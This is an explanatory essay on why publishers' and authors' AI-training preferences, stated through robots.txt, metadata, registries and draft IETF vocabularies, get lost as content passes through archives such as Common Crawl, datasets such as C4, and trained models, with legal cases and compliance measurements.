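# Why stated preferences fail to follow content through chains of redistribution

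## Stated preferences and the ways they are attached to content

A *stated preference* is a declaration by an author, publisher or developer of which uses of a work they allow and which they disallow. The work may be writing, a picture, a dataset or an AI model published online. For example, a newspaper may ask AI companies not to train on its articles, or a model developer may rule out certain applications of a model. Whether the preference is legally binding can depend on the jurisdiction. EU law permits automated analysis of works (text and data mining) unless the rightholder has reserved it, so the same line of text can be a reservation of rights in the EU and only a request elsewhere.

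Preferences about AI are recent, but people mostly state them with older tools. The best known is robots.txt, which dates from 1994, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a body that considers the internet's long-term technical direction, held a workshop on opting out of AI training. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969; Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes publishers using robots.txt, terms of service and metadata inside files, as well as putting up paywalls and blocking crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) outright. A publisher who wanted to opt out had to ask each AI vendor how to do it, then keep watching for new vendors and changed policies. Publishers and AI vendors disagreed about much at the workshop, but they quickly agreed that this arrangement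 served neither side.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is now drafting a common format for these preferences. In the draft, an opt-out from AI training is written `train-ai=n`. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) shows two places to put it, robots.txt and the header that a web server sends with each page.

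The person who states a preference is often not the author of the work. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, call whoever expresses the preference the *declaring party*, a term that does not imply authorship. Someone who posts on a social network has no access to the network's robots.txt, and even the owner of a small website may never have edited the file their hosting company supplied. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of opt-outs on national webs, starts from the expectation that many of them come from vendors' default settings. A crawler's operator who finds a rule in robots.txt can therefore conclude only that it came from the server. Some works also have no single author. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, give the example of a music track with several singers,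 a songwriter, a producer and a sample from another musician.

Works also tend to pass through several parties before anyone trains a model on them. Suppose a photographer licenses a picture to a magazine, which puts it on its website. An archive copies the website, a research group builds a dataset from the archive, a company trains a model on the dataset, and a second company builds an app on the model. Each transfer is a *hop*, and anyone who receives the work and passes it on is an *intermediary*. Five hops separate the photographer from the maker of the app. Participants at the workshop considered it very common for AI developers to train on material that someone else had crawled.

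A dataset still contains the picture itself, so a preference could in principle accompany it that far. The trained model contains only learned parameters and uses all of them for every task, so nobody can switch off one picture's contribution. A condition such as "no military uses" therefore cannot be applied to that picture alone after training. Nottingham and Krishnan report that a developer who wants to respect such a condition can either leave the picture out or train a separate model for each combination of conditions, and that neither option appeals to vendors.

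### Location, embedding and registry

*Attachment* is the tie between a preference and a work. The workshop discussed three forms of it.

A preference attached by location applies to whatever is at a particular address. Robots.txt works this way. The basic weakness of this method is that the preference doesn't follow the work when somebody copies it to another site.

Embedding puts the preference inside the file, for instance in an image's metadata, so that it is copied along with the file. But software routinely strips metadata to make files smaller or to protect privacy.

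A registry is a database that stores the preference next to an identifier for the work. Often the identifier is a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the content, which still matches after resizing or other small changes. Anyone who receives a file can compute its fingerprint and look up the preference, wherever the file came from. Registries can work in fairly closed trades such as commercial music, but several workshop participants pointed to problems in applying them to the internet, which is much larger and more varied.

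The boundaries between these forms are somewhat unclear. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, classed server headers as a location-based method, a type that only the site's controller can use. The workshop's list of possible standards work puts them under embedding. A server sends the header with the file, but the header is not part of the file, so an archive that saves only the file loses it. Keller expected developers to need both location-based methods and methods that follow the individual work. News sites and software code change too often for anyone to label each version, while images, recordings and e-books circulate as separate files that can carry a label or match a fingerprint.

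### Allowed, disallowed, unknown

The draft vocabulary has three categories of use: training a generative AI model, giving such a model a work that the user did not supply, and search. For each category, a declaring party can allow the use, disallow it or leave it out, which gives the recipient a value of *allowed*, *disallowed* or *unknown*. The statement `train-ai=y, search=n` allows training, disallows search and leaves the remaining category *unknown*. A work with no statement is *unknown* in all three categories.

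Keller and Thomson's draft allows a recipient to replace an unknown preference with a default, but does not specify which default to use. This choice matters a great deal in practice because so much of the web has no stated preference. A page from 2005 has no statement about language models, since its author had never heard of them, and under an opt-out system the page is therefore available for training. Some workshop participants found this especially troubling.

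A recipient may also receive several statements about the same work, and these may conflict. The draft's rule for combining them applies to each category of use separately. If any statement disallows the use, the result is "disallowed". If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the result is "allowed". Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

The rule is equivalent to ranking unknown lowest, allowed in the middle and disallowed highest, then taking the highest value among the statements received. Losing a statement can therefore never make the result more restrictive on this scale. If a "disallow" is lost, the result stays the same if another statement also disallows the use, and otherwise falls to "allowed" or "unknown". So the errors do not cancel out over many works. As long as recipients treat unknown as permission, every error that matters permits a use that somebody objected to.

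The rule also works against an author who wants to be in the training data, because a platform's blanket `train-ai=n` prevails over a `train-ai=y` embedded in the author's file. The draft lets a contract or other specific arrangement override the machine-readable statements, but that helps only those in a position to make one.

### One photograph on two sites

The robots.txt on the photographer's own site contains `train-ai=n`, but the magazine that licensed her picture has no rule about AI on its site. A crawler that visits the magazine's site and not hers finds no statement and records "unknown".

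The magazine had permission to publish the picture, and the crawler's operator read every statement there was to read, so nobody disobeyed anything. If the operator's default is to use whatever nobody has forbidden, the picture still goes into the training data.

The combining rule is no help, because it works on the statements a recipient holds and this recipient holds none. Visiting both sites is not quite enough either. The rule combines statements about the same work, so the operator must first notice that two files at two addresses show the same picture. If the magazine cropped and compressed its copy, a byte-by-byte comparison will miss the match. The possible outcomes look like this:

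| What the operator has collected | Value for AI training |
|---|---|
| The photographer's file only | Disallowed |
| The magazine's copy only | Unknown |
| Both files, without noticing that they match | Disallowed for one, unknown for the other |
| Both files, recognised as one picture | Disallowed |
| Only the copy, from a magazine that states `train-ai=y` for its whole site | Allowed |

The last row is arguably the worst for the photographer, because the magazine has declared a permission that she may never have given and the operator has no reason to look further. Keller thought training datasets were relatively likely to contain several copies of the same work, with an opt-out on only some of them, and wanted developers to search for the copies without one. Location-based opt-outs help little with that search, since an address does not describe what the picture looks like.

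### Four ways for a preference to fail

The photographer's preference was lost in transfer. Copying and metadata stripping usually cause such losses, but smaller accidents can too. Hutiri and colleagues note that a page redirect can erase a preference that someone stated earlier. In these cases, the intermediary could have kept the statement and was often the only party that ever had it.

In other cases nobody recorded the preference. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, has a field for naming the datasets behind a model. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, only 7.1% of the models there declare their training datasets that way. When the field is empty, a later user cannot find out whose terms to look up. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.5% of datasets labelled as permissively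 licensed include the complete licence text. For the rest, even a careful intermediary has no text to pass on. Only the publisher, or a host that insists on complete entries, can fix these omissions.

A preference can also arrive intact but go unrecognized. Software processes only the methods its makers have built in, and when a statement uses another method, the recipient, in the words of Keller and Thomson, "will remain ignorant of that preference." A capitalization error can have the same effect, because labels in the draft format are case-sensitive. If a webmaster writes `Train-AI=n`, software cannot parse the line, and every preference in it becomes unknown. The webmaster believes the site is closed to training, but the crawler's record is the same as if the line did not exist.

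Finally, a recipient may understand a preference and ignore it. The draft does not prevent this, because it leaves recipients to choose whether to follow a preference. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, the discussion site Reddit alleged that the AI company Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's pages. No court has decided whether that is true. There is broader evidence that some operators behave this way. Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements in which compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, and in which malicious bots posed as other bots with fewer restrictions.

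American law offers limited help against such conduct. It forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the publisher Ziff Davis argued in a suit against OpenAI that robots.txt is such a measure. The court disagreed and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign (Sookman, 2025).

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a recipient failed to understand a notice or ignored it. Hutiri and colleagues recount that researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and text. Any notice still attached to an item in the dataset had not been lost along the way, but the software that assembled CommonPool may have been unable to read it, or the people in charge may not have cared. The difference matters for the remedy, since a clearer format will not help if the recipient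 already understands the notice and ignores it.

### Licences bind strangers, contracts bind parties

The kind of legal claim behind the preference largely determines whether anyone can make such a recipient stop. A copyright licence and a contract can be enforceable against very different people, even if they contain the same words.

The standard illustration in American law is *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about telephone listings on CD-ROM. ProCD sold a cheap edition with a licence that limited it to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought it and resold the listings online. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but it held Zeidenberg to the licence as a contract he had accepted by using the software. It wrote that contracts generally affect only their parties, whereas "a copyright is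 a right against the world." The court gave the example of someone who finds a copy on the street. The finder has agreed to nothing, so the licence does not affect them and they may do as they please with the listings. They still may not freely copy ProCD's search program, which is also on the disc and is protected by copyright.

A copyright licence applies even to people who have never heard of the author, because copying the work legally requires permission and the licence grants it only on certain conditions. Someone who copies in breach of those conditions may be infringing copyright, not merely breaking a promise. Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer* recounts the case that established this for open licences. A company had put a programmer's code into its commercial software without following the licence, and the appeals court held that the terms were conditions of the permission, so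 violating them was infringement.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used family of open licences, builds on the same principle. Under these licences, every recipient automatically gets an offer from the original licensor, however many hands the work has passed through, and anyone who shares the work must keep the licensor's notices with it. But the licence does not apply to uses covered by an exception to copyright. If a court finds that AI training is fair use, the licence's conditions do not apply to that training. Keller describes the European opt-out as a reservation of rights rather than a separate prohibition, so it removes the exception for text and data mining, and the developer needs permission again unless another exception applies.

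A contract has no such reach, and two of Reddit's lawsuits show how much one step of redistribution can change. Reddit accused Anthropic of scraping its platform directly, and the federal judge who sent that case back to state court found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. The other suit is against Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool. In that case, the text allegedly came from Google's search results, not from Reddit's site. Breach of contract is not among the claims listed in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The reasoning in *ProCD* would explain the omission, since somebody who takes the text from Google has not obviously agreed to anything with Reddit. Reddit relied mainly on the ban on circumvention, pointing to the system Google uses to keep bots out of its results, which, unlike robots.txt, is designed to block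 visitors. The court let most of those claims go ahead.

A contract can fail even against someone who visits the site directly. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* describes a California federal court's ruling that copyright law displaced the contract and tort claims that X Corp., the owner of the social network X, had brought over scraping. X Corp.'s non-exclusive licence to its users' posts mattered to the ruling, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024). The judge in Reddit's case against Anthropic took the opposite view of displacement, and the two companies were still arguing the point before a San Francisco judge in August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). A platform in X Corp.'s position does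 not own the copyright in its users' posts and may also be unable to enforce its contract against scrapers.

The photographer is better placed in one respect because she owns the copyright in her picture. If training on the picture requires permission, she can assert that copyright against a crawler's operator she has never dealt with. Her contract with the magazine is a weaker tool because it doesn't bind the operator, which never signed it. The contract could require the magazine to put `train-ai=n` on its own site, and she could sue the magazine for failing to do so.

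## Robots.txt rules, which stay with the website when content moves

If the magazine wanted to keep AI crawlers away from the photographer's picture, it would probably start with its robots.txt. Nearly every website has one. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found at least one instruction in the file on 94% of 12 million sites in July 2025. A short example looks like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
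Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Before downloading anything else from a site, a compliant crawler fetches `/robots.txt` from the site's top level and looks for a group of lines with its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, finds `Disallow: /` and should fetch nothing more, because the rule covers every path that begins with a slash, as all paths on the site do. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, may fetch everything, including the drafts folder, because a crawler with its own group ignores the group marked with an asterisk. Any other crawler follows the asterisk group, so it should stay out of the drafts folder but may fetch the rest.

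A robots.txt file covers only the host that serves it. A magazine that keeps its pictures on `images.magazine.example` needs a separate file there, or it may close its articles to a crawler and leave the pictures open. Each rule gives only a crawler's name and a path, so it cannot identify a picture that somebody has copied to another site. A new rule also does not affect copies that a crawler has already made.

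Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that robots.txt began as a way to reduce the load on servers. That helps explain why its rules cover fetching a page and can't specify what may be done with the page afterwards.

### Platforms write many of the rules

Whoever runs the server controls its robots.txt, and on a hosted site that may be a company the author has never dealt with. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda measured how often such companies make the choice. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if it completely blocked a known generative-AI crawler or stated an objection to AI training. To find who wrote each opt-out, Lawenda compared the files with the templates of platforms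 and hosting companies, and looked for identical files on different sites.

Only 45,837 sites opted out, and the share of sites that did so ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults produced 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country.

The 78% is the Czech figure, and nearly all of it comes from one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. Around August 2026, Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search and disallows AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of the Czech shops carry the default line. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%.

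In Lawenda's data, default opt-outs reached 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while opt-outs that owners had to switch on themselves reached at most 2.1%. A crawler's operator therefore learns little about an author's wishes from the presence or absence of an opt-out, because many owners have kept their platform's default. It is still an open question whether that default counts as the rightholder's decision under EU law.

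These figures need some correction because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its records mostly lack the sites that block it. To measure the problem, Lawenda checked 10,000 random domains from the Slovak registry. Of the reachable sites, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Vendor defaults accounted for 30% of these opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. Platforms do influence opt-outs, but less than the list figures suggest.

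The study also found that among listed sites that opted out by naming crawlers, only 18% to 53%, again depending on the country, blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The true share is probably higher because of the same bias. Still, if a site blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, its pages can reach OpenAI or anyone else through Common Crawl.

Artists who publish on hosted sites often have firm views about AI crawlers but no robots.txt file they can edit. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file. Another five said they also posted on platforms whose robots.txt they could not edit. The researchers recruited through artists' own social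 and professional networks, so the sample probably cares about AI more than most artists do, which makes its low use of robots.txt more striking.

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites. Among the leading hosting services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt. ArtStation, a portfolio site that hosted about a fifth of the artists, didn't let them edit the file or opt out of AI crawling. The much smaller Carbonmade disallowed AI crawlers for every artist it hosted. Squarespace offered an AI opt-out switch, which 17% of its artists had turned on.

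Lawenda found that 0.19% of Squarespace sites in general used this switch. The two samples differ in country, year and type of site, but artists used the switch roughly ninety times as often, which suggests that they care much more than the average site owner. About five in six of the artists on Squarespace had still left it off.

### How far crawlers obey

The large sites that supply much of the training text restricted AI crawlers much faster than the small ones. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, examined the websites behind three AI training datasets. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in those datasets in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of all tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively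 maintained domains. News publishers added restrictions fastest. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

The rush to block AI crawlers then slowed. Liu and colleagues tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites until October 2024, when roughly 8% to 14% were blocking at least one AI crawler. The rates were higher among the very largest sites. By then, 484 sites had lifted their restrictions on GPTBot, many because their publishers had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

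*terms.txt* describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system." When a publisher drops a rule, an outsider can't tell from the file whether it has sold permission or changed its mind. Future PLC, the publisher of TechRadar, removed GPTBot from the robots.txt of more than ten sites in May 2024, and three months later its chief executive said the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

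Whether the rules work depends heavily on the kind of crawler. Liu and colleagues put restrictive robots.txt files on their own test sites and monitored the crawlers that visited. Most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed, with one major exception, Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance. Most of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not obey.

More recent figures come mainly from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells licences to AI companies. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. The share was 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday.

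PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the identified bots that fetch pages for users of AI assistants reached forbidden pages on European sites. The 2025 figures count requests from all AI bots, while the 2026 figure covers one type of bot in one region, so the difference doesn't show that compliance has recovered. TollBit also counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator says about its own policy. A low count for a newer bot may only mean that few sites have named it in robots.txt yet.

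This evidence suggests that training crawlers follow robots.txt more often than artists expect. Among artists who had just learned of the file, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. For training data, the bigger problem is probably that a crawler can follow every rule on the photographer's site and still collect her picture from the magazine's.

### A request in American courts

In the Ziff Davis suit against OpenAI, Stein (2025) held that robots.txt is not an access control under the American ban on circumventing such controls (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Under the statute, a measure such as a password controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor must apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. Stein reasoned that a crawler can open a page despite robots.txt without taking any step beyond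 "impertinently disregarding the request". He added that disregarding a request would not be circumvention anyway, which he limited to acts comparable to decryption or breaking into a computer.

Ziff Davis asked to refile the claim with more detail. It alleged that reputable companies configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the rules after employees found that obeying them hindered their work. Stein refused three days after the first ruling. On Ziff Davis's own account, the file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to follow it, and a custom among reputable companies does not change that. Both orders address robots.txt only under the ban on circumvention, so they do not settle whether ignoring the file could matter to another legal claim. A win would also have covered only part of the alleged copying, because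 Ziff Davis says OpenAI also took its articles from existing collections of scraped pages.

Ziff Davis had one favorable precedent, a 2007 Pennsylvania case about the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. At the time, the archive checked a site's current robots.txt before showing stored copies of its pages, so the file actually kept users from viewing them. The court accepted robots.txt as an access control in that situation, and Stein distinguished the case on that ground. The case is also a rare example of a site's robots.txt governing copies on someone else's server, which happened because the archive had chosen to check the site's current file.

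Reddit's suit against SerpApi involved SearchGuard, the system that protects Google's search results. According to Internet Cases, a law blog, SearchGuard uses tests such as CAPTCHAs to tell people from bots. The court treated it as an access control but dismissed a separate claim under a provision about measures that protect a copyright owner's rights. As Loeb & Loeb explain, SearchGuard blocks access but doesn't control what people do with the content once they have it. So even a technical barrier would no longer protect Reddit's posts after they were copied from Google's results.

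European courts have also considered whether robots.txt can validly reserve rights. Lawenda lists two decisions from 2024. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted the file as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. The District Court of Amsterdam, in a case about a news monitoring service, found that a robots.txt excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. The Dutch decision is awkward for publishers because a file that names individual crawlers will nearly always leave some out.

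### Signals about use

Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals in 2025 to let publishers state how their content may be used. The publisher adds a line to robots.txt, such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), the line can cover search, AI training and AI input, which means giving the page to a model to use in an answer. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a field for what a bot may keep and reshare. According to PPC Land, the field's options range from storing nothing, to indexing and quoting with a link, to reproducing the content in full.

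A line like this applies even to crawlers that the publisher has never heard of, which is a clear improvement. But it creates a risk that a plain `Disallow` avoids, since a crawler that obeys `Disallow` makes no copy. A crawler that obeys `search=yes, ai-train=no` still copies the page, and its operator then has to remember that the copy is for search only. Because the signal is in robots.txt and not in the page, the operator must store the two together and pass both on. If it shares only the page, the next recipient can't tell from the copy that the publisher didn't want it in training data.

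To deal with intermediaries, Cloudflare has also proposed that a bot's request name the company behind it and the intended use, for instance `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"`. This would tell the website who was asking, even through a chain of tools, but it would not attach the website's own preference to the content. Cloudflare can punish a bot that abuses the signals by withdrawing its trusted status across more than 20% of web domains. That does little to deter a company that gets the same pages from a dataset and never visits the sites.

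The company can also block crawlers. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default kept training crawlers and AI agents off pages with advertisements on newly registered customer domains. Blocking is much stronger than a line in robots.txt, but Lawenda points out that blocking in the network leaves no trace in the site's files. If somebody else copies the page, a later recipient who checks the original site's robots.txt may find no objection there.

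Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025 by a group of publishers and web companies, is an attempt to add licence terms to a robots.txt refusal. A line in robots.txt points to a separate file with a machine-readable licence, which can specify payment or credit for particular uses. A willing AI company can then accept those terms, whereas robots.txt alone can only turn it away. But a recipient who has only a copy of the page never sees the line that points to the licence. If the publisher also embeds the licence in the work, it can be stripped out like any other metadata.

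These formats use different labels. Cloudflare's line has `ai-train=no` where the IETF's draft has `train-ai=n`, so a program that reads only one format will miss a preference written in the other.

### The IETF's search for a common vocabulary

The IETF chartered the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in January 2025 to end this confusion. The group was to produce two documents, one defining the vocabulary and one explaining how to attach preferences to content. Its September 2025 "last call" on the drafts, normally the final round of comments before a document moves on for approval, went badly.

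The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. On this view, a preference about "AI" makes as little sense as a preference about whether others may process a page with the Python programming language. The objection was also practical, because search engines use AI throughout their systems and a publisher that refused "AI" might drop out of ordinary search results. The group redrafted the categories around purposes, and the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that it moved its deadline by a year, to August 2026.

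Many publishers want to appear in search results without an AI summary that makes visiting their sites unnecessary. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a disagreement over whether results should show only verbatim excerpts. In a poll, 75% of participants favoured dropping the word "verbatim" to leave room for translation and text-to-speech. Some worried that a search company could train general models on publishers' pages and call it search.

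In the September 2026 draft, the search category excludes summaries, and each result must link to where the search company found the work. Companies may train models on the pages only for use in search. Permission for search overrides the other categories, so under `train-ai=n, search=y` a company may still train its ranking system on the page. The link doesn't necessarily help the author. If a crawler found the photographer's picture on the magazine's site, the result would link to the magazine.

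Participants had a more basic disagreement about AI answers. Those who wanted a category for these answers described small publishers losing visitors, and "Frankenstein recipes" that appeared under a publisher's name. Another participant replied that trying to control how people use information after publication conflicts with the bargain behind the open web. The draft now has a category for giving a model material that the user did not supply. It is still unresolved whether a user who pastes in a link has supplied the linked page.

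The group has also moved to a narrower definition of training. In April, most of the room preferred one that covered AI models in general. The September draft covers only generative models, and it excludes training a model for exclusively non-generative tasks, even if the model can generate content. Critics of a narrow definition had warned in April that a developer could train a model for one purpose and later use it for another. The current wording partly addresses that concern because it depends on how the model is actually used. But if a second company receives a sorting model and starts generating text with it, the training on the disputed pages has already happened.

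Some people would prefer the group to do less. Noble (2026) argues in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* that journalists, researchers and archives depend on crawling, and that some companies are trying to write their business models into internet standards. Some participants in the group wanted the draft to list legitimate reasons for ignoring a preference, such as research or accessibility, because libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk. Others thought such exceptions went beyond the group's mandate, and the current draft doesn't list any.

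Progress has been slow. Mark Nottingham, who chairs the group's sessions, said in March 2026 that the group moved forward at interim meetings but did little between them, according to the IETF's minutes (2026). By July, the IETF's listing showed that the draft on attachment had expired. The group also missed its August deadline. At the end of November, after that month's IETF meeting, the September version of the vocabulary was still current and still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

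Recipients would not have to respect the vocabulary even once it was finished, since the draft leaves that choice to them. Keller and Thomson also leave aside the laws and contracts that might compel a recipient to comply, and the purposes that might justify refusing. They want recipients to know what the declaring party preferred.

One passage of the draft would carry preferences beyond the first recipient. A developer that complies with preferences about training would also have to pass them on with the finished model, either by describing the preferences attached to the training material or by stating which uses of the model are consistent with them. The group has not yet decided whether to keep this passage.

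## Common Crawl, an archive between publishers and AI developers

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied public web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download the copies for free. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a typical month, in which its crawler, CCBot, collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. AI developers have relied heavily on these copies. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* reports that filtered Common Crawl text made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020 that led to ChatGPT. The image dataset LAION-5B also comes from Common Crawl.

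### One article on its way to a model

Suppose a newspaper published an article in March 2019, when its robots.txt allowed every crawler, and added a rule against CCBot in 2023.

CCBot visited in April 2019, found no objection and copied the page. Common Crawl stored the copy in a WARC file, a web archive format that keeps the page's code together with the headers the server sent, so any preference in either is preserved. In February 2024, Common Crawl searched its WARC files to see how many domains used each kind of opt-out. It stores robots.txt files separately, so a user has to match them to pages by host name. The archive's record of the newspaper's wishes is fairly complete, but it dates from 2019.

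The 2023 rule doesn't change that record, because Common Crawl doesn't revisit old captures when a site's robots.txt changes. The block also keeps any notice the newspaper later adds to its pages out of the archive, because CCBot no longer fetches them. Search Engine Journal cites a sample of 100 news sites in which 79% blocked at least one AI training bot. Those that used to admit CCBot probably still have years of articles in the archive.

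The article then passes into a dataset. Common Crawl also publishes WET files, which contain only the text of each page, without headers or code. Researchers at Google used the WET files from April 2019 to build C4, a cleaned collection of English web text. One cleaning rule deleted every line containing the phrase "terms of use", because so many pages carried boilerplate notices. If the newspaper had written "Our terms of use forbid automated copying" under the article, the rule would have deleted that line too. In the version of C4 on Hugging Face, each entry has the text, the page's address and the time of capture. The address is the only remaining link to the newspaper, and a careful user could use it to look up the newspaper's current wishes.

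Filters of this kind mostly select for quality. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* describes developers who kept pages similar to ones Reddit users had upvoted, or dropped pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. A well-edited news article will usually pass both tests, whether or not its publisher wants it used to train AI.

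The developer typically trains the model on the text without its web address. The finished model contains no record of which text came from the newspaper, and a developer who learned of the newspaper's objection in 2023 could honour it fully only by training the model again.

### Why deletion is hard

The June 2026 crawl fills 100,000 WARC files, so an average file contains about 21,000 pages from many sites. An index lists each page's file and starting position. To delete one article, Common Crawl would have to write a new version of the file without it, which would shift the position of every page that follows. It would then have to correct the index, and the new file would no longer match the one that others had cited or checked. The same article may also be in many monthly crawls, since only 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in June 2026 were at addresses that CCBot had never visited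 before.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Rich Skrenta (2025), who directs Common Crawl, gave this as the reason the organisation does not edit its files after publication. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

Hiding an article's address stops people from looking it up individually, but dataset builders can still get the article by downloading whole files from the lists that Common Crawl publishes with each crawl.

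The argument from integrity is also weaker for the WET files, which are text extracts that Common Crawl makes from the WARC files. In June 2026 they took up about a fifteenth of the space. Common Crawl could regenerate them without the objecting publishers' articles and leave the WARC files unchanged. Developers could still extract the articles from the WARC files themselves, but they would lose the easiest way to get them.

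### Three years of removal requests

According to PPC Land's timeline, The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove its articles, a few months before the newspaper sued OpenAI. Common Crawl agreed to remove them.

Rights Alliance, a Danish group that enforces copyright for media companies, made similar requests in July 2024. That September, its *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) announced that CCBot had stopped copying the Danish sites and that Common Crawl would review its existing datasets to remove their content. The group knew this would not remove the content from copies already passed on, such as C4, which users had downloaded from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August alone. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the group that Common Crawl had removed about half of the content.

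At that time, Common Crawl's users had no easy way to learn about any of this. When someone asked on its mailing list in April 2025 why some websites were missing, Lindahl replied for the organisation that users "don't directly see publishers who send us legal letters" (*Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, 2025). Common Crawl began publishing the names in its Opt-Out Registry in September 2025.

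On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had checked Common Crawl's statements against the archive. Articles from The New York Times and the Danish publishers were still available, and PPC Land reports that the content files showed no modifications since 2016. Reisner also explained that many news sites send the full text of paywalled articles to every visitor and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. CCBot never runs that code, so it saves the whole article. Reisner estimated that the archive held millions of news articles and wrote that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers.

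Skrenta denied this the same day. CCBot identifies itself, obeys robots.txt and doesn't log in to any site, and Common Crawl publishes its code. Skrenta wrote that nobody there had ever described removal as instantaneous or complete, and that a small team was working through an archive of many petabytes. On this account, the search tool returns an empty result because of how the index works, not to mislead anyone. Skrenta also pointed to tens of thousands of academic papers and public-interest projects that have used the data, many of them unrelated to AI.

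Two other arguments favor Common Crawl. Publishers choose to send full articles to visitors who haven't paid, partly so that search engines can read them. *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a commentary on the investigation, notes that publishers could build stricter paywalls. Deleting pages on request also makes an archive a poorer historical record, because the people with the most reason to ask may be those with something to hide.

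I think this defence holds up better for crawling than for removal.

In its terms of use, Common Crawl reserves the right to remove any crawled content at any time. On the day of Skrenta's reply, the Dutch anti-piracy agency BREIN reported that Common Crawl was removing over 2 million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. Either Common Crawl can delete old captures after all, or "removing" meant hiding them and skipping the articles in future crawls. In the second case, the publishers had good reason to feel misled, because the AI developers they were worried about could still get the text.

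The News Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, then wrote to Common Crawl. In its letter of 29 April, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), it complained that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. It asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request and to forbid AI uses in its terms. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counted 20 publishers in the group opting out, including CNN and NBC.

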